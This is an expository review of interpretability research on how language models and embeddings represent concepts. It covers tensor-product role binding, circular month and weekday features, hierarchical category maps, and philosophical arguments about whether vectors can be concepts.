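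For language, Zhang and McCoy used 29,645 sentences made from 77 occupations and five verbs. One example is "the actor will see the chef", whose three pairs are actor–subject, see–verb and chef–object. They measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in the vectors that the encoder reproduces. R² was between 0.90 and 0.94 for three embedding models. For language models, they used the last layer's hidden state at the final period, the first position where the model has processed the whole sentence. R² was lower for these vectors, at 0.74 for GPT-OSS-20B, 0.71 for Qwen3-8B and 0.64 for OLMo-2-13B. Zhang and McCoy suggest that the fit is worse because language models aren't trained to summarize a sentence in the period's hidden state.

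The missing part may matter less than its size suggests. For one of the small networks that reversed sequences, R² was only 0.83, yet the replacement never changed the output. A companion paper by McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tried a similar replacement in GPT-OSS on six kinds of task, including arithmetic, syllogisms and turning active sentences into passive ones. The replacement covered the hidden states at every layer for the part of each prompt that varied. With the best choice of roles, accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points.

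### Analogies, probes and dictionaries from one formula

Zhang and McCoy also show that several familiar methods for studying hidden states should work if the states have this form, and they built a version of each method from the encoder alone.

If we subtract the vector for "the nurse will see the chef" from the vector for "the actor will see the chef", the verb, the object and b cancel, which leaves W((actor − nurse) ⊗ subject). Subtracting "the nurse will help the pilot" from "the actor will help the pilot" leaves the same thing. The vectors for the four sentences therefore form a parallelogram, like the one that "king" and "queen" were supposed to form. In the small networks, such analogies led to the correct sequence 99.2 percent of the time, even though the program could also answer with one of the input sequences.

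A probe for the subject can undo W as well as possible, unbind the subject role, and compare the result with every filler vector. Each step is linear, so the whole probe is linear. For the embedding models, probes built this way were 90 to 100 percent accurate, compared with 96 to 100 percent for probes trained in the usual way. The object probe uses the same filler vectors and differs only in unbinding the object role.

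The dictionary of a sparse autoencoder gets one entry for each filler–role pair, for a total of 159 entries (77 subjects, 77 objects and five verbs). Without further training, these dictionaries reproduced 92 to 99 percent of the variance, slightly less than most of the trained dictionaries. They do better than the encoder because they start from the hidden state itself and can adjust the strength of each entry. Such a dictionary lists "actor as subject" and "actor as object" separately and doesn't indicate that both involve an actor. If the tensor product account is right, some of the entries that researchers treat as elementary concepts are made of parts.

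These derivations explain why the methods work, but most of them don't need the multiplication. The sentence analogies would still hold if "actor as subject" and "actor as object" had unrelated vectors, since the shared terms would still cancel. A high R² doesn't show that the vectors are built by multiplication either, because the encoder for the embedding models had 128 numbers per filler and only 82 different words, which is enough freedom to give every pair a vector of its own.

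### Words in unfamiliar roles

The two accounts differ on whether the encoder can handle a word and role it has never seen together. If it has learned "referee" only as an object, it can represent "referee as subject" only if the network builds both from a common vector.

Zhang and McCoy kept seven nouns out of the subject position and seven others out of the object position while training the encoder. On sentences that put these nouns in the positions withheld during training, the embedding models' average R² was 0.95, compared with 0.97 on ordinary test sentences. This is encouraging, but much of the 0.95 comes from the other words in each sentence, which were in familiar roles.

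McCoy and colleagues used a stricter test, in which up to five pairs were new at once. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct a list of words from the hidden state at the period after it, then gave that decoder the encoder's approximation of that state. If the pairs had unrelated vectors, the decoder could only guess the order of five words in unfamiliar positions, and would be right once in 120 tries. In Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, it got between 86 and 90 percent of such cases completely right. Accuracy was zero without a penalty added to the encoder's training, as one would expect if an encoder trained without the penalty memorizes pairs. The encoder for GPT-OSS also generalized well on most of the six tasks, but not on arithmetic.

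### Moving "polite" from the tourists to the economists

The scheme also predicts how to edit a sentence inside a model. Subtracting polite ⊗ object-adjective from the hidden states and adding polite ⊗ subject-adjective should turn "the economists stopped the polite tourists" into "the polite economists stopped the tourists". McCoy and colleagues made this edit in GPT-OSS while it was converting sentences to the present tense, and the model gave the output expected for the edited sentence in 98 percent of cases. The average success rate was 90 percent over 31 types of edit on all six tasks.

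Most of these edits also changed the hidden states of later words. When McCoy and colleagues edited only the word's own hidden state, replacing the word with another worked almost as reliably, but moving it to a new role worked much less often. The model seems to store a word's identity mostly in that word's hidden state, and to spread information about its role over the rest of the sentence.

It is less clear what the roles represent. In "the actor will see the chef", the actor is the first noun, the grammatical subject and the one who sees. All of Zhang and McCoy's training sentences have this form, so the encoder's "subject" vector could stand for any of the three. The three do not always coincide, since in "the chef was seen by the actor" the actor is still the one who sees but is no longer the subject.

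Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, compared sentences of this kind, whose similarity in grammar does not match their similarity in meaning. In four language models, two sentences had similar representations when their syntax was similar, whether or not they described the same person doing the same thing to the same person. People's similarity judgments did depend on who did what to whom. Overall similarity is a crude measure, as "hot" and "cold" show, but Denning and colleagues also found little sign of this information in any subset of the hidden units. Some attention heads did capture it, independently of syntax. The models can therefore extract this information, but it affects their sentence vectors much less than grammar does.

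### Phrases inside phrases

In principle, tensor products can represent nested sentences. For "Ann thinks that dog bites man", the whole matrix for "dog bites man" becomes a filler, and we multiply it by a role for what Ann thinks. But the representation grows quickly with nesting. If every vector has 100 numbers, "dog bites man" takes 10,000 numbers, and the same clause inside Ann's thought takes a million.

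Neither team tested nesting of this kind. Zhang and McCoy leave sentence trees to future work. McCoy and colleagues did use sentences with phrases inside phrases, such as "the illustrator who surprised the gardener next to the tall editor", but they gave each position its own label, such as "adjective in the phrase that modifies the subject". Success with such labels shows that a model distinguishes nested positions, but not that it represents a clause the same way wherever the clause occurs.

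In all seven language models that McCoy and colleagues studied, roles that counted a word's position from both ends of the sentence fitted the hidden state at the period better than roles based on syntax, even when the decoder had to produce the sentence's grammatical tree. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the decoder reconstructed 71 percent of the more complex sentences exactly from the real hidden states, and 96 percent from the encoder's approximations of them. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model follows the scheme imperfectly and that the encoder's approximations follow it more closely.

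Grammatical structure does matter elsewhere in GPT-OSS. In both "the dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" and "the dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", moving "popular" to the librarian takes it from the fifth word to the eighth, but the grammatical change differs. If the model recorded only word order, the edit for one sentence would work on the other. In eight such comparisons, the edit for the sentence's own structure worked at least 94 percent of the time. The edit for the other structure almost never worked when the sentences contained phrases like "behind the tutor", but it worked in up to 61 percent of cases with relative clauses ("who the professor stops"). The model may therefore record roles in relative clauses partly by word order.

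### Binding by addition

A transformer has a hidden state for every token, so it doesn't have to squeeze a whole sentence into one vector and can use a simpler kind of binding. Suppose a text says that Box Z contains coffee and Box M contains a stone. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed that the model gives each pair its own label, made of two vectors. The model adds one vector to the hidden state of "Box Z" and the other to that of "coffee", so that it can match them later. It uses a second label in the same way for "Box M" and "stone". When the researchers swapped the labels on only one side, such as the contents, by adding and subtracting the difference between them, the model's pairing switched. Random vectors had no effect. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) traced these pairings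 to a small subspace that records the order in which the items appear.

Adding labels works here only because the items stay in separate vectors. If the model added all four hidden states together, the pairing would disappear, as it did for dog + agent + man + patient.

Images raise the same problem, since a picture of a red square and a green circle contains the same colors and shapes as one of a red circle and a green square. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) made vectors for 36 combinations of six colors and six shapes in three models that process both images and text. They tried to make each model respond as if, for example, a red square in the picture were a blue triangle. At every position in the image, they measured the hidden state's component along the red-square vector, removed it and added the same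 amount of the blue-triangle vector. They counted an attempt as a success only if the model's output included the blue triangle, left out the red square and still described a third object correctly.

| How they found the vectors | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of hidden states | 78.1% | 35.9% | 75.3% |
| Linear probe | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, restricted to 10 dimensions | 44.2% | 46.8% | 17.9% |

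Simple probes almost never worked, probably because they had learned whatever separated the training images rather than what the model uses. Results improved in all three models when the probes used only the ten dimensions that six colors and six shapes would need if color and shape were simply added together.

Savietto and colleagues take the success of the averages in Qwen and Gemma as a sign that binding is additive. The steering test is weak evidence for that, because it replaced one whole combination's vector with another's and never added a color vector to a shape vector. The similarities between the 36 vectors are better evidence, because they depended on whether two combinations shared a color or a shape, and hardly at all on which color or shape they shared.

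But adding color and shape vectors binds them only while each object has its own place in the image. If the vectors for several objects merge, a purple star and a blue heart have the same sum as a purple heart and a blue star. The models do make such errors. Savietto and colleagues showed them pictures of up to 40 colored shapes and asked whether, for instance, a purple heart was among them. The closer the most similar other object's vector was to the purple heart's, the more often the models missed a purple heart that was there or reported one that was not.

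## Which concepts do not lie along a single line?

Some concepts need more than one direction. In language models, the months of the year lie on a circle, years lie on a curve, and a category such as "bird" may have several boundaries. A straight line can still be a good approximation for an open scale such as historical years. Defenders of the linear representation hypothesis correctly reply that a circle lies in a plane and is therefore linear in a wider sense, but this gives up the idea that every concept is an amount of something along one direction.

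### One month later

If the twelve months are spaced 30 degrees apart around a circle, the offset for "one month later" changes from month to month. With January at (1, 0), February is at (0.87, 0.5), so the offset between them is (−0.13, 0.5). July is at (−1, 0) and August is at (−0.87, −0.5), so the offset from July to August is (0.13, −0.5), the opposite vector. The twelve offsets add up to zero, so averaging them to build a semantic axis gives the zero vector.

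Each step from one month to the next is the same rotation. Multiplying any month's vector by the matrix with the rows (0.87, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.87) gives the next month's vector. This rotation is a linear map, but adding a fixed vector cannot take every month to the next.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features of this kind in language models. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that vary independently or that never occur together. The latitude and longitude of places form a reducible feature because they are roughly independent. A circle is irreducible because one coordinate restricts the other. If the months lie on a unit circle, a month whose first coordinate is 1 must have 0 as its second.

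Engels and colleagues grouped similar entries in the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders and tested whether each group was irreducible. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century each appeared in order around a circle in one of the 1,000 groups. All three groups ranked in the top 30 for irreducibility. They found few other irreducible features that they could interpret, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

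To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as what day is two days from Monday. They located the circle in the hidden state at "Monday", moved the state to another day's position on it, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with an average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the entire hidden state. The circle therefore contains nearly all the information these models use about which day the question mentions. However, a model can have a circle and still answer poorly. GPT-2 has one for months but got only 10 of 144 month questions right, while Llama got 143.

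### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition to count forward in months, instead of rotating the circle by the right number of months. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February.

They showed this by copying part of the hidden state at layer 18 from one prompt to another. When they copied it from the question about August to an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to output 14, or sometimes 114, and never became more likely to output a month. When they copied in the other direction, from "6+8=" to a question about months, the model tended to output "February".

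The sums also lie on circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 4, 14 and 24 share a point, so each point corresponds to a last digit. The circle with period 2 separates odd from even numbers. The same 28 neurons compute sums for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. At the position where the model gives its answer, a calendar circle appears reliably only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

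The two results are compatible. The experiments of Engels and colleagues indicate that the model reads the month from the calendar circle, while Feucht and colleagues show that it doesn't calculate by moving around that circle.

### Between Monday and Tuesday

The points between the days on the circle might also represent something. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts the hidden state slightly toward Sunday and "very late on Monday" toward Tuesday, and they suggested that the circle represents time continuously.

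Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts but interpreted them differently. In Llama-3.1-8B, clock times moved a weekday by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the weekday about as far.

They also gave the model sentences that end just before an hour, such as one about when a train leaves on Wednesday. Moving the vector for "Wednesday" halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by about a minute at most. They then used early and late times to calculate a direction outside the circle's plane. Moving the vector equally far along this direction changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model thus represents time of day mostly along a separate direction, at an angle of 88 degrees to the plane of the weekdays.

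When the text was uncertain about the day, as in "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the hidden state stayed in line with one of the two days and moved toward the center of the circle, so it didn't fall in the gap between them either. The weekdays therefore behave like seven separate points arranged in the order of the days. Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays are themselves discrete, so a continuous quality such as color might give a different result.

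### Where the circles come from

Karkada and colleagues assume that co-occurrence depends only on distance, and both circles and curves follow from this assumption. An invented example with four seasons shows why it produces a circle. Each season has a PMI of 0.5 with itself, 0 with its neighbors and −0.4 with the opposite season. Word vectors are built from the eigenvectors of this table. In the order summer, autumn, winter, spring, one eigenvector is (1, 0, −1, 0). Multiplying the table by this vector gives 0.5 × 1 + (−0.4) × (−1) = 0.9 for summer, −0.9 for winter and 0 for the other two, so the eigenvalue is 0.9.

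Because the table looks the same from every season, shifting this pattern by one season gives another eigenvector, (0, 1, 0, −1), also with eigenvalue 0.9. After the usual scaling, these two patterns put the seasons at four evenly spaced points on a circle: summer at (0.67, 0), autumn at (0, 0.67), winter at (−0.67, 0) and spring at (0, −0.67). The two remaining eigenvectors have eigenvalues of only 0.1.

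The two patterns are a cosine wave and a sine wave with one cycle per year. Twelve months also allow waves with two or more cycles per year. If co-occurrence falls off smoothly with the distance between months, the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues, so the months form a circle that the faster waves bend only slightly.

### Years and other open scales

A scale with two ends, such as historical time, also produces waves, but they don't complete a whole number of cycles. Let x run from −1 at one end of the scale to 1 at the other, and suppose that the table's entries shrink with distance as exp(−distance/σ). Karkada and colleagues show that the first wave is then

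sin(k₁x), where k₁ = π − arctan(σk₁).

If σ = 1, the entries shrink by a factor of 2.7 over half the scale, and k₁ is about 2.03. For a scale from 1700 to 2020, the first wave would have these values:

| Year | 1700 | 1780 | 1860 | 1940 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wave | −0.90 | −0.85 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The years are in the right order, though the early and late ones are squeezed together. The wave also peaks around 1984 and then falls, so 2020 gets the same value as 1948. Even so, the wave's correlation with the year over the whole scale is 0.98, which makes a straight axis a good first approximation.

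The second wave is about two-thirds as strong as the first. It is high in the middle and low at both ends, so together the two waves bend the row of years into a horseshoe, and faster waves add ripples to it. A linear probe can still recover the year accurately, because a weighted sum of several waves can correct the errors of the first. Karkada and colleagues prove for cycles that the squared error of the best probe shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of components it uses. Wikipedia word vectors for the years 1900 to 2020 also followed this rule.

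Real text is not perfectly symmetrical. The curve for years in Wikipedia vectors has kinks at the two world wars, which many articles discuss. Gemma 2 2B splits years into single digits, so its hidden states for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are more alike than the theory predicts.

Cyclic concepts are harder to read along a single line. If months lay on a perfect circle, the best linear probe would explain only 63 percent of the variance in the numbers from 1 to 12, because December (12) would be next to January (1). This may partly explain why, in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), how well linear probes could read the year usually predicted a model's accuracy on questions about time better than how well they could read the month or day. The paper attributes the difference to the many ways months and days are written across languages and date formats.

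### Is temperature a straight line?

The vectors for temperature words should be arranged more like those for years than those for months. If co-occurrence depended only on distance along the scale, "freezing", "cold", "warm", "hot" and "boiling" would lie along a curve. The first coordinate would put most of them in order, and the second would separate the two extremes from "lukewarm". This is an inference from the theory, which Karkada and colleagues did not test on temperature words.

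Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, come closest to directly testing whether a concept lies along a single line. In Gemma 2 2B, they made steering vectors for 18 terms for water, from "ice" and "snow" to "boiling water" and "steam", and for every degree from −20 to 110 °C. They calculated offsets from colder to warmer items. A single direction for warmth would make these offsets nearly parallel, but their average cosine similarity was 0.16 for water and 0.24 for Celsius. The average similarity between each water offset and its Celsius counterpart was 0.07.

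The two sets nevertheless had similar shapes. When two changes in water had similar offsets, the matching changes in degrees tended to have similar offsets too. The rank correlation was 0.62, compared with an average of 0.31 after Cowley and colleagues shuffled the labels. They found the same kind of match in two models with 32 billion parameters.

Cowley and colleagues think the offsets differ in direction because both sets lie on curves, which would fit the prediction. But snow and steam differ in more than temperature, which could also explain the result, and noise may have lowered the similarities, since many of the steering vectors for single degrees worked poorly. A usable axis could also exist despite the low similarities, because 49 offsets with an average cosine similarity of 0.16 to one another still have an average similarity of about 0.4 to their mean.

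### Categories inside categories

A taxonomy doesn't lie along a single line, and the step from a thing to its category can't be a fixed offset. If the same vector v led from Tokyo to Japan and from Osaka to Japan, then Tokyo + v would equal Osaka + v, and the two cities would have the same vector. A matrix can map both cities to Japan by removing what distinguishes them. For example, if Tokyo is at (1, 0.5) and Osaka is at (1, −0.5), a matrix that keeps the first coordinate and sets the second to zero sends both to (1, 0).

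Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, calculated maps of this kind with a method based on Hernandez and colleagues' work on facts. They fitted a separate map for each level of five hierarchies, covering places, people, organizations, living things and research topics. In Llama 3.1 8B, directions calculated from these maps identified the right category for 75 percent of names from parts of the hierarchies not used to fit the maps. When they shuffled the correct answers within each level, accuracy fell below 2 percent in all four models they tested, so the maps do more than distinguish one level from another, such as cities from countries.

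They also edited the hidden states, for example by subtracting the direction for "part of France" from "Paris" and adding the one for "part of Germany". In Llama 3.1 8B, the edits made the model prefer the new category 56 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for random directions. In Qwen3 14B, the maps identified the categories of living things 80 percent of the time, but edits succeeded only 12 percent of the time. The information about those categories was easy to read, but there is little evidence that the model used it in this form.

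*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* instead treats a category as a region. Each attribute m, such as having feathers, has a direction d_m and a threshold τ_m. A thing with the vector v belongs to a category if

v · d_m ≥ τ_m for every attribute m that the category requires.

A category that combines two attributes can be impossible to describe with one direction, even though each attribute has its own. Suppose a category consists of the vectors whose two coordinates are both positive. Then (1, 1) belongs to it, but (3, −1) and (−1, 3) do not. Since (1, 1) is the midpoint of the other two, its projection onto any axis is halfway between theirs, so any threshold that includes (1, 1) also includes at least one of them.

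The paper proves that these regions form a lattice, in which any two categories have a broadest category that both include and a narrowest category that includes both. This is true of any table of yes-or-no attributes, even one made from random directions, so the proof alone is not evidence about language models. The evidence comes from comparisons with WordNet. For animals in Llama 3.1 8B, the directions had an F1 score of 82.5 at predicting attributes that GPT-4o had labeled (100 would mean no misses and no false alarms), compared with 45.3 for random directions. At predicting which categories include others, the scores were 77.1 and 47.3, respectively.

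Combining categories worked less well in some examples. A search for things that are both a horse and a zebra returned "horse", "pony" and "stallion", none of which is a zebra.

### Linear in a wider sense

A plane is a linear subspace, and a matrix can pick out the part of a hidden state that lies in it. Engels and colleagues therefore agree that their circles are linear in this sense. They split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims, that every feature lies along one direction and that a hidden state is a sum of a few features, and they dispute only the first. In their version,

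x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …,

where each f is a short list of numbers, such as the two coordinates of a month, and each matrix V places that list in its own part of the hidden state x.

This lets a model meaningfully add different concepts, but not two values of the same concept. A model can still add a month to a city, but adding January to July gives the center of the circle, which is not a month. A dictionary that lists January and July as separate entries also omits the order of the months, which is the main thing the circle represents.

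Others use the word "linear" even more loosely. Freenor and Alvarez (2025), in *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, model the step from a sentence to its negation as a rotation on a sphere. They present their results as support for the linear representation hypothesis, although the rotation follows an arc rather than a straight line. The vectors they predicted for negated sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 with the actual vectors. This figure is hard to interpret because a sentence and its negation usually have similar vectors already.

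The wider claim would be trivially true if it required only that each concept lie in some subspace, since any twelve points lie in a subspace of at most twelve dimensions. To be testable, it must also limit the number of dimensions and require that changing one feature leaves the others unchanged.

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) describes small gated recurrent networks, an older type, that learned to repeat a sequence of tokens. The smallest ones stored the tokens by magnitude instead of direction, in layers like those of an onion. Decimal numbers work in a roughly similar way, since 527 stores three digits in one dimension by giving them different sizes. As numbers increase, the tens digit climbs from 0 to 9 and starts again, so no linear probe can read it, and no subspace contains that digit alone. Networks with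 128 or more units did learn a separate subspace for each position. The smallest networks are a counterexample to the claim that all networks represent every feature linearly, but they are tiny and were trained on an artificial task.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether a language model's hidden states for weekdays are the sum of a day vector and a context vector. If they are, a new context should shift all seven days by the same vector. The researchers took about 33,000 web page excerpts, each ending in a weekday, and replaced that day with each of the other six. In the plane where the weekdays form a circle, hidden states for the same weekday typically lay 0.65 circle radii from their average. Subtracting the shift that all seven days shared in each context reduced this distance to 0.23. The shared shift accounts for about seven-eighths of the variance, and part of the rest comes from contexts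 that enlarge or shrink the circle.

Lampinen and colleagues' direction for factual answers is harder to reconcile with the additive claim. A long conversation reversed the order of some answers along that direction, but adding the same vector to every answer would shift them all equally and preserve their order.

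## Is a vector that behaves like a concept a concept?

A vector that researchers can read, use to steer a model and combine with other vectors may still not be a concept, if concepts require more than that. Some objections are empirical, since experiments can show whether a network recombines what it has learned and whether its similarities match those of people or other networks. Others depend on one's theory of concepts, which determines, for example, whether two people with different knowledge share the concept of a dog, or whether a system that has only read about heat can refer to it. Several objections rule out the simplest view, on which a concept is a fixed point and its meaning consists of its distances to other points, but none rules out vectors in general.

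### What concepts have to do

Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, defines them as "recombinable elements of deliberate conscious thoughts". Thinking that birds fly, for example, uses the concepts of birds and of flying. On a strict reading, a system without conscious thought has no concepts, whatever its vectors do. Most of the debate about vectors uses a looser standard, which is whether something does the work that concepts do for people:

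- **Sorting:** telling dogs from wolves.
- **Similarity and typicality:** people accept that a robin is a bird faster than they accept that a goose is one.
- **Combination:** understanding "apartment dog" on first hearing it.
- **Inference:** drawing conclusions from what one knows about dogs.
- **Reference:** being about actual dogs.

*Word meaning in minds and machines* (Lake and Murphy, 2020) illustrates inference with the example of a woman who says she can't come to a reception "because of Fred". When she adds that Fred is her dog, the listener works out that someone has to feed Fred and let him out.

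### Concepts as regions

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors developed the best-known geometric theory of concepts. *Conceptual spaces* (Gärdenfors, 2000) presents it as a bridge between theories that treat thinking as the manipulation of symbols and theories based on neural networks. The dimensions of a conceptual space are qualities by which people judge things to be similar or different, such as temperature, weight, or the hue, saturation and brightness of a color. A property like "red" is a region in one group of related dimensions. A concept like "apple" combines regions for color, shape, taste and so on, with information about how they are correlated and how much each matters.

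Gärdenfors proposed that these regions are convex, which means that anything between two members is also a member. One way to get such regions is to give each category a prototype, its most typical member, and assign everything to the nearest prototype. If the prototypes for cold, warm and hot air are 5, 20 and 35 °C, then "warm" covers everything from 12.5 to 27.5 °C. In more dimensions, a thing x is closer to prototype p than to prototype q if

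x · (q − p) < ½ (|q|² − |p|²).

The left side is a dot product with the offset between the prototypes, so each boundary is a threshold along a direction such as the cold–hot axis. A region bounded only by such thresholds is convex.

This argument requires one prototype per category and straight-line distance. In *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, Hernández-Conde objects that all the arguments for convexity rest on controversial assumptions.

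The theory of conceptual spaces supports the idea that concepts are geometric, but it does not imply that a language model's vectors are concepts. In the theory, a concept is a region, not a single point or direction. The dimensions of the space come from perception, while those of a word vector come from text. *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations* (2018) presents this basis in perception as a way to connect symbols to the world.

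### Why concepts might be vectors

*Why concepts are (probably) vectors* (Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues, 2024) argues that psychologists have found concepts to be graded, rule-like and relational, among other things, and that vectors are the most promising format that can represent all of these properties.

Vectors can easily account for typicality, since the vector for "robin" can be closer to the vector for "bird" than the vector for "penguin" is. But we can infer little about what a concept is from typicality, because people find some even numbers more typical than others, although "even number" has a strict definition.

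Piantadosi and colleagues represent facts and relations with vector symbolic architectures, which bind two vectors by multiplying them one coordinate at a time. Suppose Washington = (1, −1, −1, 1) and Virginia = (1, 1, −1, −1). Their product, (1, −1, 1, −1), can represent the fact that George Washington was born in Virginia. Dividing it by the vector for Washington gives (1, 1, −1, −1), the vector for Virginia. If we add the product for Lyndon Johnson and Texas to the product for Washington and Virginia, dividing the sum by the vector for Johnson gives the vector for Texas plus some noise. The result of binding has only as many coordinates as each original vector, whereas a tensor product has more.

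The meaning of a vector, on this account, comes from its role in a computation. A computer without built-in fractions can store one as a pair of whole numbers and add two of them by the rule

(a, b) + (c, d) = (ad + cb, bd).

For ½ + ⅓ this gives (5, 6), or ⅚. The 5 is a numerator only because of its role in the rules. Philosophers call this view of meaning conceptual role semantics.

Piantadosi and colleagues point out that very simple systems, including grids of cells that switch on and off, can imitate any computation, so the fact that vectors can imitate whatever concepts do is weak evidence that concepts are vectors. They prefer vectors because these also resemble the activity of neurons and handle similarity naturally. But no single model yet combines all these advantages. Binding works best with random vectors, which are nearly at right angles to each other, so random vectors for "dog"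 and "wolf" would not be similar. Piantadosi and colleagues suggest that each task, such as judging similarity or producing a definition, may use its own projection of a shared concept vector.

### The same concept in two systems

In the 1980s and 1990s the philosopher Paul Churchland argued that concepts are positions in the space of a neural network's activations. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore replied that this gives no way to compare concepts across two systems. My concept of a dog can be close to yours only if our spaces have the same dimensions, but two brains or networks may have different numbers of neurons, wired differently. To find which of your dimensions corresponds to my "temperature" dimension, we would already need to know what the dimensions mean, which the theory was supposed to explain.

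Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, looked for a way to assess similarity across different neural systems, and Churchland adopted their answer, which is to compare the distances within each system. Suppose one system has a single dimension, with ice at 0, snow at 1 and fire at 5. Another has two, with ice at (0, 0), snow at (1.2, 1.6) and fire at (6, 8). The coordinates can't be compared, but the distances can:

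| | Ice to snow | Snow to fire | Ice to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Second system | 2 | 8 | 10 |

The second system is the first at twice the scale, so the three things have the same relative positions in both.

*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) applies a more refined version of this idea to 23 language models from six families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In one test, the researchers put about 300 words into the same short prompts and calculated a table of similarities between the hidden states for each model. They then scored how well each pair of tables matched, with 1 meaning that one model's arrangement of hidden states is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other's. For most pairs of models, the score stayed above 0.7 through nearly all the layers. Agreement was much lower when they scrambled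 the words across the prompts or compared language models with word2vec or GloVe. Word co-occurrence therefore doesn't fully explain the match.

They also examined how context moves a concept. For about 1,000 words, they subtracted the hidden state in a neutral prompt ("Thinking of the following concept: knife") from the one in a prompt about, for example, the feelings that a knife evokes. If every word moved the same way, one direction would account for nearly all the variation in these differences, but the best single direction accounted for only 7 to 15 percent. Words with many close neighbors in word2vec tended to move less, and concrete words stayed closer to the average direction than abstract ones.

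This pattern carried over from one model to another. Hu and colleagues used Qwen to predict how a word such as "knife" would move in Llama. They measured how similar the word's displacement in Qwen was to those of other words, then averaged the other words' displacements in Llama, weighted by those similarities. The predictions captured part of what was specific to each word, whereas predictions with shuffled weights were no better than chance. A concept in these models is therefore not a fixed vector, but its relations to other concepts are similar enough across models to help predict how it moves.

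These results answer much of the objection about dimensions, but not a related one that Fodor and Lepore called the problem of collateral information. A veterinarian and a child who is afraid of dogs know very different things about them, so the concept of a dog may have different neighbors in each mind. *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* argues that Laakso and Cottrell's simulations can't solve this problem. The new evidence doesn't test the problem well, because the 23 models are all transformers trained on large and probably overlapping collections of text. Hu and colleagues found that more capable models had displacements that agreed more closely with those of their most capable model, but they could not separate the effect of capability from that of the quality of the training text.

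The comparison also relies on spelling to match "fire" in one model with "fire" in another, and distances alone may not be enough to match them. In the invented language of ice, snow, fire and oven, swapping the two cold words with the two hot ones leaves the table of co-occurrences unchanged, so its structure can't determine which pair is hot. A real vocabulary has far fewer such symmetries.

Churchland thought it was enough for two people's concepts to be similar, but Fodor and Lepore thought that people must share the same concepts to agree or disagree about anything. No experiment can decide between these requirements, even with a perfect measure of similarity.

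### A typical pet fish

Fodor and Lepore also argued that concepts can't be prototypes, because prototypes don't combine the way concepts do. A goldfish is a typical pet fish, but it is neither a typical pet, like a dog, nor a typical fish, like a trout. Suppose three coordinates record whether something lives in a home, lives in water and is bright orange. If pet = (1, 0, 0) and fish = (0, 1, 0), their sum is (1, 1, 0). A goldfish is (1, 1, 1), which differs from the sum because neither the pet vector nor the fish vector includes the color orange.

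One reply is that vectors can be combined in ways other than addition, which measurably fails for many phrases. A network can use learned information about goldfish to supply the color. Lake and Murphy think people do something similar with new phrases. To understand "apple train", people have to work out a plausible connection between apples and trains.

Fodor and Lepore would say that this concedes the point. Someone who knows what pets and fish are understands "pet fish" without having seen one, so the meaning of the phrase can't depend on knowing about goldfish. On their view, a prototype is something people know about a concept, not the concept itself. Experiments can measure how well a model predicts typical examples of new phrases, but they can't settle whether those examples are part of the phrase's meaning. A defender of vectors can accept the distinction between a concept and its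 prototype, since a vector that represents "pet fish" need not be the vector of a typical pet fish.

### Jerry loves Paul

Anyone who can understand "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry". In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that this property, called systematicity, is a basic feature of thought, and that symbols explain it because both thoughts contain the same parts in a different arrangement. They argued that neural networks either lack systematicity, which makes them bad models of thought, or have it because they implement a system of symbols, in which case the symbols explain it.

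Tensor products show that vectors can be systematic in principle. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) reviews tests of trained networks in which researchers control which combinations appear in training. Standard transformers are almost perfect at putting a familiar word into a familiar kind of sentence where they haven't seen it before, but they fail almost completely at building new kinds of sentences, such as ones with more deeply nested phrases than those in training. Some of these failures come from accidental patterns in the tests, and transformers do much better once researchers remove those patterns.

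Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on many small, randomly generated languages, so that it had to learn to infer the rules of a new language from a few examples. According to Millière and Buckner, it matched people's accuracy on new instructions and made similar mistakes. Critics found that the model failed when an instruction required more repetitions than appeared in its training.

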